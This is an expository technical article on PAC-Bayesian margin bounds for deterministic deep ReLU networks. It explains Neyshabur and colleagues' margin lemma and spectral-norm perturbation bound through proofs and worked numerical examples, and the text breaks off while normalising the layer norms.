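# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for deterministic deep networks: Neyshabur's perturbation method and its norm-based bounds

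## The problem and the tools: test error, margins, weight norms and PAC-Bayes

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee that a model which does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. In classification, a learning algorithm takes labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "lorry", and returns a predictor. The training error is the fraction of those examples that the predictor gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong, and the generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Practitioners usually estimate the test error on held-out examples. A bound instead gives an upper limit on the test error using only the training data and the predictor, and theorists hope that a good bound will also identify the property of the predictor that keeps the gap small.

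PAC-Bayes theory bounds the test error of predictors that make random choices. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the guarantee holds with high probability and up to a stated error. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) uses the theory to bound the test error of an ordinary deep network with fixed weights. The bound depends on the size of the network's weight matrices and on how decisively the network classifies its training examples.

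### Why counting parameters fails

If a predictor is chosen before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, implies that its test error exceeds its training error on m examples by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. This argument fails for a trained predictor, because the algorithm chose it for its low training error on those same examples. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which requires training and test error to be close for every predictor in a class at once, including whichever one the algorithm returns. In a class of M predictors, the M chances of failure add up, so keeping their total at most δ increases the allowed gap to √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)).

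Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, applies this formula to two cases. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples, a best observed error of 0.26 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.062, so the test error is at most 0.322 with 95% confidence, which is a useful bound. The second case is a small network with 100 hidden units that reads images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose weights can only be +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. Even if one of them classifies 10,000 training images perfectly, the bound on its test error is about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which these inputs do not reproduce.) An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more carries no information and is called vacuous.

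However, ln M grows in proportion to the number of weights. Real-valued weights have the same problem, because the VC dimension, which replaces ln M, also grows with the number of parameters.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that the problem with such bounds goes deeper than looseness. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained standard image networks without changing the optimiser's settings. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Without any regularisation, its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on random labels. The networks could also fit images of Gaussian noise.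 On ImageNet, with around a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, again with no retuning.

The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, parameter count, sample size and optimiser, so a bound that depends only on these has the same value for both. Whatever its constants, that value must be at least about 0.90, the generalisation gap of the network trained on random labels, even though the other network's gap is about 0.14.

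Explicit regularisation does not explain why the network generalises. With or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, the same network's test accuracy stayed between 85.75% and 89.31%. In his doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur (2017) found a second pattern that contradicts predictions from parameter counts. He trained networks with a single hidden layer of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. A parameter count predicts that adding more units would then widen the gap between training and test error, but the test error kept falling, even once the weights outnumbered the training examples.

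The random-label result is still the usual way to state the puzzle, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses much the same terms. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and an informative bound must also use something like margins, norms, priors or the geometry of the data. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that margins and norms already play this role for linear classifiers, where they govern generalisation regardless of the number of weights.

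### Networks, margins and norms

The network in what follows has d layers and no bias terms. It multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W₁, applies the ReLU function φ(z) = max(z, 0) to each coordinate, multiplies by W₂, and so on:

$$f_w(x) = W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\,\phi(W_1 x)))$$

The vector w contains all the entries of all the weight matrices. Each layer has at most h units (the width), and each weight matrix has at most h rows and h columns. Every input has Euclidean length at most B. The m training examples are independent samples from one distribution, and each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples. The network outputs a vector with one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

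The margin on an example is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If the scores are 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3 and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.6. The margin loss at level γ is the probability that the margin is at most γ:

$$L_\gamma(f_w) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[f_w(x)_y \le \gamma + \max_{j\ne y} f_w(x)_j\Big]$$

A hat marks the same quantity on the training set, so $\hat L_\gamma(f_w)$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. The example with margin 0.6 counts as correct at γ = 0.5 and as an error at γ = 1. Raising γ makes the criterion stricter, so the loss cannot decrease. At γ = 0 the margin loss is the ordinary error rate, with ties counted as mistakes, so L₀ is the test error and $\hat L_0$ is the training error.

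A margin means little without a measure of the size of the weights, because multiplying the last weight matrix by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. The bounds measure this size with two norms. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Take the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. For the spectral norm one looks for the direction that W stretches most, which here is (1, 1). This vector has length √2, and W sends it to (3, 9), of length √90, so the factor is √45 ≈ 6.71. In the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), W stretches by only √5. The squares of the two factors add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm, and this holds in general: the Frobenius norm combines all the stretching factors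 of a matrix while the spectral norm keeps only the largest. Hence

$$\|W\|_2 \le \|W\|_F \le \sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_2$$

The two norms are nearly equal when one direction dominates, as in this example, but differ by a factor of √h when a full-size matrix stretches every direction equally.

The spectral norm matters for deep networks because it multiplies across layers. ReLU never lengthens a vector, so the network's output has length at most B·‖W₁‖₂·‖W₂‖₂⋯‖W_d‖₂. Dividing γ by this product cancels out the tenfold rescaling.

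### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from a probability distribution Q for each prediction, rather than to each individual predictor. Q, called the posterior, may depend on the training data in any way. The theorem compares Q with a second distribution P, called the prior, which we must fix before seeing the data. Despite the Bayesian names, Q need not come from Bayes' rule and P need not express anyone's beliefs.

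The distance between the two enters through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and large when Q concentrates on weights that P considered improbable. For posteriors of the form w + u, where w is the trained weight vector and u is random noise, the theorem in the version that Neyshabur and colleagues use is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

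$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L_0(f_{w+u})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\hat L_0(f_{w+u})\big] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\big)}{m-1}}$$

The theorem bounds the expected test error of the randomised network by its expected training error plus a penalty, which grows with the KL divergence and shrinks as the training set grows. With m = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty alone reaches 1 when the KL divergence is about 6,235, or roughly m/8. Beyond that, the bound is vacuous whatever the training error.

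McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind for arbitrary priors in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998), and in the 1999 journal version he presented them as an alternative to the VC dimension. These early results covered restricted posteriors. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) proved a guarantee for every posterior at once, with the penalty √((KL + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2)/(2m − 1)). For large m this is about a quarter of the penalty above, which Neyshabur and colleagues credit to another 2003 paper by McAllester.

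The displayed version is also loose because Neyshabur's thesis derives it by simplifying a sharper inequality. Write K for 2(KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1), so that the displayed penalty is 2√K. The sharper penalty is K + √(K·L), where L is the expected training error. Replacing L by 1, its largest possible value, and using K ≤ √K when K is below 1 gives 2√K. This simplification loosens the bound most when the training error is small, as it typically is for deep networks. If the KL divergence is 1,000 and m is 50,000, then K is about 0.04. A randomised network with no training errors would have a penalty of 0.04 under the sharper inequality and 0.40 under the simpler one.

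### Why the prior must come first

For a countable list of predictors, the prior P divides the allowed failure probability δ among them before training, giving predictor f the share P(f)δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of f exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(1/(P(f)δ))/(2m)) with probability at most P(f)δ. These probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every predictor at once, and it is tighter for predictors with larger P(f). The prior must be fixed before training, because otherwise one could put all of its probability on the trained network, and the formula would give a tiny gap even if that network had fitted random labels.

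Real-valued weights need another argument, because a continuous prior gives each single weight vector probability zero. McAllester starts from one fixed classifier and writes Δ for the absolute difference between its training and test error. Averaged over training sets of size m, exp((2m − 1)Δ²) is at most 4m. This bound still holds after also averaging over classifiers drawn from the prior, and the two averages can be taken in either order because the prior does not depend on the sample. So for all but a fraction δ of training sets, the prior average of exp((2m − 1)Δ²) is at most 4m/δ, which means that most of the prior's mass is on classifiers whose training error is close to their test error. Changing from the prior to a posterior Q adds a KL divergence term, and the average of Δ² under Q is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4m/δ))/(2m − 1).

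The bound holds even if the prior is wrong, but a prior that puts little mass near good weights makes the KL divergence large and the bound too loose to be useful.

### Noise against accuracy

To use the theorem one needs distributions whose KL divergence is easy to compute, and Gaussians are the standard choice. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at zero with variance σ² in every coordinate, and let the noise u have the same variance, so that the posterior is the same Gaussian moved to w. Then

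$$\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P) = \frac{|w|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where |w|² is the sum of all squared weights, or equivalently the sum of ‖W_i‖_F² over the layers. Alquier gives the general formula for two such Gaussians with different variances, and it has a further term proportional to the number of weights. That term vanishes when the variances agree. The parameter count then no longer appears explicitly, and norms have taken its place.

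Doubling σ divides the KL divergence by four. But a noisier network makes more mistakes, so the other term of the bound rises. A toy case shows how the two trade off. Suppose a linear classifier predicts by the sign of its score, has |w|² = 100, and gives each of 50,000 training inputs, all of length 1, a score of 0.4 on the correct side of zero. Gaussian noise on the weights shifts each score by a Gaussian amount of standard deviation σ, so the noisy classifier errs with the probability that this shift exceeds 0.4 in the wrong direction. With δ = 0.05 the theorem gives:

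| Noise σ | KL divergence | Expected training error | Penalty | Bound on expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 312.5 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The best row has an intermediate value of σ. Each row is a separate guarantee, because σ belongs to the prior and we must fix it before seeing the data. To pick the best of the five rows afterwards, we split δ five ways, which adds only ln 5, about 1.6, to the KL divergence.

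How much noise a deep network's predictions can tolerate depends on the weights that training reached. Sharpness is the rise in training loss when one perturbs the weights, and flatness is its opposite. The bound is the sum of the training error of f_w, its expected sharpness and the penalty. Neyshabur argues from this that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation and must be considered together with a norm. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy tuned the noise numerically and obtained non-vacuous bounds for randomised networks on a two-class version of MNIST.

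The left side of the theorem is an average over u, but people who train a network use f_w itself. A low average error does not guarantee a low error for f_w, because f_w could misclassify inputs that almost all its perturbed copies get right. Shrinking the noise until the copies coincide with f_w does not help, because |w|²/(2σ²) goes to infinity as σ goes to zero and the bound becomes vacuous. A guarantee for f_w therefore needs an argument that noise large enough to keep the KL divergence small still leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged.

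## Turning a guarantee for a randomised network into one for the trained network

Neyshabur and colleagues prove a margin lemma that turns a guarantee for the noisy copies f_{w+u} into one for the trained network f_w, provided that the noise usually changes the network's scores by less than a quarter of the margin level γ. Their perturbation bound gives the size of noise that meets this condition, in terms of the layers' spectral norms. The proofs use little more than the triangle inequality and the definition of the KL divergence.

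### The margin lemma

Choose γ, δ and the prior P before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m training examples,

$$L_0(f_w) \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma(f_w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}}{m-1}}$$

for every weight vector w and every noise distribution u that satisfies

$$\Pr_u\Big[\max_{x}\,\big|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\big|_\infty<\frac{\gamma}{4}\Big]\;\ge\;\frac12$$

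|·|_∞ is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. Because the maximum over x is inside the probability, a draw of noise is good only if it moves every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input, including inputs outside the training set. At least half of all draws must be good.

Noise enters the bound only through the KL divergence on the right side. The proof uses this noise, but nobody has to add any to the network. The lemma also holds for any predictor that produces real-valued scores, not just neural networks.

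The proof first discards the bad draws. Let S be the set of good weight vectors w + u, let q be the density of w + u, and let Z be the probability that w + u lies in S, which is at least 1/2. Define a new density q̃ that equals q/Z inside S and zero outside. The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for any posterior, so it applies to the restricted posterior Q̃ with density q̃. Keeping the bad draws would add their probability to the bound twice, once for the test loss and once for the training loss. Since that probability can be as large as 1/2, these two terms alone could make the bound vacuous.

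The next step compares margins. Under good noise the correct score and the highest other score each move by less than γ/4, so the margin moves by less than γ/2. Take the earlier example with scores 2.0, 1.4 and −0.3, whose margin is 0.6. At γ = 1, good noise keeps that margin between 0.1 and 1.1, and the prediction cannot change. In general, for any weight vector w̃ in S:

- If f_w misclassifies an example, its margin there is at most 0, so the margin of f_w̃ is below γ/2. Hence $L_0(f_w) \le L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})$.
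- If f_w̃ has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, then f_w has a margin below γ there. Hence $\hat L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w}) \le \hat L_\gamma(f_w)$.

Now apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to Q̃, with the margin loss at γ/2 in place of the error rate. The theorem allows this because it holds for any loss between 0 and 1 that we fix in advance. Putting the two inequalities on either side of it gives

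$$L_0(f_w)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\hat L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})\big]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\big)}{m-1}}\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\big)}{m-1}}$$

The proof uses half of the margin γ to move from the fixed network to its noisy copies on the training set, and the other half to move from the noisy copies back to the fixed network on new data.

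### What the restriction costs

The chain above contains the KL divergence of the restricted posterior, which is awkward to compute, while the lemma contains that of the original one. To relate them, split the integral that defines KL(Q‖P) into the part inside S and the part outside. Inside S, q equals Z·q̃. Outside, q equals (1 − Z)·q̃ᶜ, where q̃ᶜ is the density of the bad draws alone, with distribution Q̃ᶜ. Collecting the logarithms of Z and 1 − Z gives

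$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=Z\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)+(1-Z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q^c\|P)-H(Z),\qquad H(Z)=-Z\ln Z-(1-Z)\ln(1-Z)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so we may drop the term for the bad draws. H(Z) is at most ln 2, which Neyshabur and colleagues round up to 1. Dividing by Z, which is at least 1/2, leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+H(Z)}{Z}\;\le\;2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+1\big)$$

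Substituting this into the penalty gives 4√((KL + 1 + ½ ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)). Since 1 < ln 3, the last two terms in the numerator sum to less than ln(6m/δ), which proves the lemma.

The restriction at most doubles the KL divergence, which multiplies the penalty by at most about √2. With m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 1,000, the penalty is 0.40 for the randomised network and 0.57 for the fixed one. The penalty alone reaches 1 at a KL divergence of about 3,109 for the fixed network, about half of the 6,235 for the randomised one.

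The doubling is avoidable for Gaussians. With the earlier Gaussian prior and noise, both of variance σ², ln(q/p) at the point w + u equals |w|²/(2σ²) + u·w/σ². If the good set contains −u whenever it contains the noise u, then u·w averages to zero over the good draws, and the restricted KL divergence is exactly |w|²/(2σ²) + ln(1/Z). The restriction adds at most ln 2, about 0.69. The full set of good draws may lack this symmetry, but the proof also works with a smaller set inside it, as long as that set has probability at least 1/2. One can use the draws in which every layer's change has a spectral norm below some threshold, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm. Neyshabur uses this set in his thesis, with an earlier version of the lemma in which the KL integral runs over the good set only, but he still keeps the factor of 2.

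The constant 4 is also larger than necessary. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Mukherjee, 2020) starts from a tighter PAC-Bayes theorem, whose penalty is √((KL + ln(m/δ))/(2(m − 1))). The steps above then give √((KL + ln(3m/δ))/(m − 1)), with 1 in place of 4. For a KL divergence of 1,000, the penalty falls from 0.57 to 0.14, and avoiding the doubling as well brings it to 0.10. These savings matter to anyone who computes the bound, but they don't change how it depends on the network.

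Mukherjee's own theorem bounds the test error of the randomised network, whereas the margin lemma gives a bound for f_w itself. He requires the noise to move the outputs by less than γ/4 on the training inputs only. That is enough for an inequality between training losses, so he can bound the test error of the noisy copies by the training margin loss of f_w at γ/2. But the inequality $L_0(f_w) \le L_{\gamma/2}(f_{\tilde w})$, which would extend the guarantee to f_w, concerns new inputs, where his condition does not limit how far the noise moves the outputs.

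A margin loss counts examples, so small changes in the weights usually leave it unchanged and gradient methods cannot minimise it. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) point out in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that training must therefore use a different loss from the one in the bound. They avoid margins by assuming that the loss and the network are smooth.

### The same argument for linear classifiers

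Splitting the margin in two predates its use for deep networks. Neyshabur and colleagues describe their proof as essentially the same as the proofs of earlier PAC-Bayes margin bounds for linear predictors, by Langford and Shawe-Taylor and by McAllester. In *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002), Langford and Shawe-Taylor studied classifiers that predict by the sign of w·x, with w and x scaled to length at most 1.

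Their prior is a standard Gaussian. The posterior equals the prior in every direction perpendicular to w, and along w it keeps only the part of the Gaussian beyond a threshold μ. The two distributions differ only along w, so the KL divergence is ln(1/F̄(μ)), where F̄(μ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds μ. For large μ this is roughly μ²/2, however many dimensions the weights have.

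A larger μ makes the random classifier follow w more closely, because its component along w grows while the random part stays the same. On an example with margin γ, the random classifier errs with probability at most F̄(μγ). Setting μ = 3/γ reduces this bound to about 0.001 and gives a KL divergence of about 9/(2γ²). With γ = 0.25 and no margin errors on the training set, the resulting bound for the randomised classifier drops below 1 at around 100 examples and below 0.5 at around 200.

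Langford and Shawe-Taylor give two ways to bound the fixed classifier's error. The simpler one uses the fact that each random weight vector has a mirror image, in which the component perpendicular to w that matters for the input has the opposite sign. At least one of the two agrees with the fixed classifier on that input. So whenever the fixed classifier errs, at least half of the random ones do, and its error rate is at most twice theirs. The factor of two also applies to the training error in the bound, which makes the bound much looser when that error is substantial. A deep network also need not agree with the majority of its noisy copies.

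Their other route is the one that carried over to deep networks. They choose the noise so that it raises the number of margin violations at γ/2 by at most a small fraction ε, and apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the margin loss at γ/2. They then use the remaining γ/2 to turn the bound into one for the fixed classifier. The noise now has to fit into half the margin, so μ doubles and the leading term of the KL divergence rises fourfold, from 9/(2γ²) to 18/γ². McAllester made the result explicit in 2003, which made it easier to compare with older margin bounds.

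Langford and Shawe-Taylor keep the occasional harmful draws of the noise and add their probability ε to the bound. The deep-network lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues excludes those draws, which increases the KL divergence but allows up to half of all draws to be harmful. According to Lemire Paquin and colleagues, a 2020 bound for deep networks by Banerjee and co-workers keeps the whole Gaussian posterior, but its residual term for large margin changes does not shrink as the training set grows.

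The other difference is in the inputs on which the margin must be stable. For linear classifiers, it is enough that the noise rarely changes the margin much on each single example. Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ in every weight shifts the score of an input x of length 1 by u·x, which has standard deviation σ in any dimension. The margin lemma for networks requires stability on all inputs at once, and the worst input of length 1 points along u. Its score shifts by |u|, which is about σ√n when there are n weights. With n = 1,000, the tolerable noise is smaller by a factor of about 32, and the KL divergence, which varies as 1/σ², is larger by a factor of about 1,000. Requiring stability on all inputs therefore introduces a dependence on the number of weights that is absent from the linear bounds. Later work on deep networks requires stability only on each input separately.

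### Fixing γ before seeing the data

The margin lemma holds for a γ chosen before the training set is drawn. For each γ, up to a fraction δ of possible training sets may violate the bound, and the violating sets can differ from one γ to the next. Someone who picks the γ with the smallest bound after seeing the trained network's margins may therefore pick one for which the bound fails on this training set. Setting γ to a low percentile of the training margins has the same problem.

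This mistake is easy to make. Langford and Shawe-Taylor thank McAllester, in a footnote, for pointing out that their bound does not hold for all γ at once. They fix this by allowing only values of γ spaced 1/m apart and splitting δ among these m + 1 values, just as one can split it among several noise levels. With 50,000 examples, this adds ln(50,001), about 10.8, to the KL divergence.

Because a network's margins can exceed 1, a grid with a constant ratio between neighbouring values is more convenient. A grid that starts at 0.01 and increases by 10% at each step reaches 10 in 74 values. Dividing δ by 74 has the same effect on the bound as adding 4.3 to the KL divergence, and it raises the earlier penalty from 0.570 to 0.571. After training, one rounds the preferred γ down to the nearest grid value, which cannot raise the margin loss. The tolerable noise is proportional to γ, so the rounding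 increases the KL divergence by at most 21%. The grid and the prior for each of its values must be fixed before training.

### The perturbation bound

What remains is to find how much noise a deep network can absorb. Let U₁, …, U_d be the changes to the d weight matrices, and suppose that each is small compared with its layer: ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ ‖W_i‖₂/d. Then for every input x of length at most B,

$$\big|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\big|_2\;\le\;e\,B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}$$

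Here e is 2.718…, B times the product is an upper bound on the length of the network's output, and the sum adds up the relative changes of the layers. The left side is the Euclidean length of the change in the output, so it is at least as large as the change in any single score. The right side does not depend on x, so noise that keeps it below γ/4 satisfies the condition of the margin lemma for every input.

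The proof follows the error through the network. Write fⁱ for the vector that layer i of the original network produces before the ReLU, f̃ⁱ for the same vector in the perturbed network, and Δ_i for the length of their difference. Both networks start from the same input, so f⁰ = f̃⁰ = x and Δ₀ = 0. For layer i + 1, adding and subtracting one term gives

$$\tilde f^{\,i+1}-f^{\,i+1}=(W_{i+1}+U_{i+1})\big(\phi(\tilde f^{\,i})-\phi(f^{\,i})\big)+U_{i+1}\,\phi(f^{\,i})$$

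The first term is the error from earlier layers, which the perturbed matrix passes on. The second is fresh error, which arises because U_{i+1} acts on the original signal too. (The first layer acts on x directly, without a ReLU, and has only fresh error.) ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and it never lengthens a vector, so

$$\Delta_{i+1}\;\le\;\big(\|W_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\big)\,\Delta_i+\|U_{i+1}\|_2\,|f^{\,i}|_2$$

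The signal fⁱ has length at most |x|·‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_i‖₂. The claim to prove by induction is

$$\Delta_i\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)^i\,|x|_2\Big(\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2\Big)\sum_{j=1}^i\frac{\|U_j\|_2}{\|W_j\|_2}$$

At i = 0 both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds for layer i. By assumption, ‖W_{i+1}‖₂ + ‖U_{i+1}‖₂ is at most (1 + 1/d)‖W_{i+1}‖₂, so the passed-on error is at most the bound for layer i + 1 with only the first i terms of the sum. The fresh error is at most ‖U_{i+1}‖₂·|x|·‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_i‖₂, which equals |x|·‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_{i+1}‖₂·‖U_{i+1}‖₂/‖W_{i+1}‖₂. This is at most the last term's contribution to the bound, which has an extra factor of (1 + 1/d)^{i+1} > 1. Adding the two bounds proves the claim for layer i + 1. At i = d, the factor (1 + 1/d)^d is below e, which proves the lemma.

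### Three layers with one weight each

Suppose a network has three layers of one unit each, every weight is 2, and the input is 1, so B = 1. Adding 0.1 to each weight changes it by less than a third, as the lemma requires. All values stay positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

| Layer | Original output | Perturbed output | Passed-on error | Fresh error | Total change | Limit from the induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
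| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.41 | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 8 | 9.261 | 0.861 | 0.4 | 1.261 | 2.844 |

In the third layer, for instance, the perturbed weight 2.1 multiplies the previous error of 0.41 to give 0.861, and the weight change of 0.1 multiplies the original signal of 4 to give 0.4. These add up to 1.261, which moves the output from 8 to 9.261. The last entry in the table is (4/3)³ × 8 × 0.15 = 2.844, and replacing (4/3)³ with e gives the lemma's bound of 3.26.

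The gap between 1.261 and 3.26 comes entirely from rounding in the proof. If one unrolls the inequality for Δ_{i+1} without simplifying, the limit is

$$B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\Big[\prod_{i=1}^d\Big(1+\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)-1\Big]$$

which here equals 8 × (1.05³ − 1) = 1.261, the exact change. The lemma replaces the bracket by e times the sum of the relative changes, because a sum is easier to handle. Under the lemma's own condition that sum is at most 1, and then the bracket never exceeds e − 1, about 1.72, times the sum. For very small changes the constant approaches 1.

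Suppose the output of 8 is the score for the correct class and the other class has a fixed score of 0. The margin is then 8, and for γ just under 8 the margin lemma allows the output to move by just under 2. By direct calculation, each weight could rise by 0.154 before the output reached 10, but the perturbation bound guarantees that the output stays below 10 only for rises of up to 0.061. A prior and noise based on the perturbation bound would therefore need a σ about 2.5 times smaller than the direct calculation allows, and the KL divergence would be over six times larger.

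Because each layer changes by at most 1/d of its size, the errors compound by a factor of at most (1 + 1/d)^d, which stays below e at any depth. If the noise in each layer were as large as the layer itself, the factor would be 2^d, or 1,024 for ten layers.

### Bounded inputs and suitable activations

The length limit B has to hold for every input the network could receive, and the length of the longest training input may be too small. Without a limit, the margin lemma fails for these networks, because a ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f_w(cx) = c·f_w(x) for any positive number c. If noise changes the output at x at all, the change at cx is c times as large, and it exceeds γ/4 for large enough c. Practitioners can ensure a limit by rescaling each input to a fixed length or by using the range of the data. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and if these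 lie between 0 and 1, its length is at most √3,072, about 55.4. The perturbation bound then includes B = 55.4 as a factor, although typical images are shorter.

The proof used the facts that ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two numbers, and that it maps zero to zero. The Lipschitz property controls the passed-on error. Together, the two properties imply that the activation never lengthens a vector, which controls the fresh error. The perturbation bound needs both properties, although Mukherjee remarks that any 1-Lipschitz activation will do. For example, suppose a network has two layers of weight 1 and the activation φ(z) = z + 10, which is 1-Lipschitz. Changing only the second weight by 0.1 moves the output at x = 1 by 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, but the lemma's formula gives a limit of e × 0.1 ≈ 0.27. The hyperbolic tangent has both properties. The logistic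 sigmoid equals 1/2 at zero, so it has both only if one subtracts 1/2 from it.

### When the product of spectral norms is too large

Even with the best constant, the perturbation bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. Each weight matrix has one input direction that it stretches most, and it maps that direction to a particular output direction. These are its leading singular vectors. The network stretches an input by the full product only if each layer's leading output direction coincides with the next layer's leading input direction, the input lies along the first layer's leading input direction, and the signal has no negative entries for the ReLUs to remove.

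Layers with a single unit, as in the example, have only one direction and are always aligned, but layers with two units can be misaligned. Suppose that W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and that W₂ does the reverse. Both have spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. Applied in turn, they multiply each coordinate by 0.2, so the product of the norms is twenty times the true stretch. If both matrices were W₁, the largest stretch would be 4. Most cases lie in between. Applying the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) twice gives a largest stretch of 41.2, against a product of norms of 45, because its leading output direction, (1, 3), is close to its leading input direction, (1, 1).

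The gap between a matrix's spectral norm and how much it stretches a typical vector compounds with depth. For example, a wide square matrix with independent Gaussian entries, scaled to roughly preserve the length of a typical vector, has a spectral norm close to 2. The product of ten such norms is about 1,024, but a typical vector keeps almost the same length after passing through all ten matrices, and ReLUs between them would shorten it. The tolerable noise is inversely proportional to the product of the norms, so this overstatement is squared in the KL divergence, giving a factor of about a million.

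Trained networks could in principle differ from random ones in how their layers align, and the evidence on this is indirect. Neyshabur trained a network of ten layers with 1,000 units each on MNIST and measured how its layers combine. He split runs of consecutive layers in two, multiplied the Frobenius norms of the two parts and divided by the square root of the width. He then took the ratio of the whole run's Frobenius norm to this value. Two matrices with unrelated directions give a ratio of about 1, while two perfectly aligned matrices that each act along a single direction would give √1,000, about 32. He found ratios of at least about 1/4, and the trained network's ratios closely resembled those at its random initialisation. He was testing whether layers nearly cancel each other, and Frobenius norms give little information about the leading direction alone. Still, if layers combine much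 as random ones do, the spectral norm of their product is unlikely to come near the product of their spectral norms.

The same product also limits how far the output can move when the input changes, but Neyshabur's thesis shows that a test error bound based on this fact alone grows like (‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_d‖₂/γ)ⁿ, exponentially in the number n of input coordinates. The perturbation bound instead uses the product to limit sensitivity to changes in the weights. The KL divergence then brings the product into the generalisation bound only as a factor, with no exponent that depends on the input dimension.

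## Choosing the noise, paying the KL price and computing the bound

The margin lemma holds for any prior and any noise, as long as at least half of the draws move every score by less than γ/4. Neyshabur and colleagues give every weight Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ. The prior is the same Gaussian centred at zero, so the KL divergence is |w|²/(2σ²), and the best σ is the largest one that the perturbation bound allows. Finding it requires a bound on the spectral norm of a random matrix. This σ depends on the trained weights, but the prior must not, and the last step of the proof deals with that.

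### Giving every layer the same spectral norm

Noise of a single size suits all the layers only if the layers have similar norms. ReLU makes it possible to arrange this without changing what the network computes. Because φ(cz) = c·φ(z) for any positive c, multiplying one weight matrix by c and dividing another by c leaves every output as it was. Let β be the geometric mean of the spectral norms,

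$$\beta=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)^{1/d}$$

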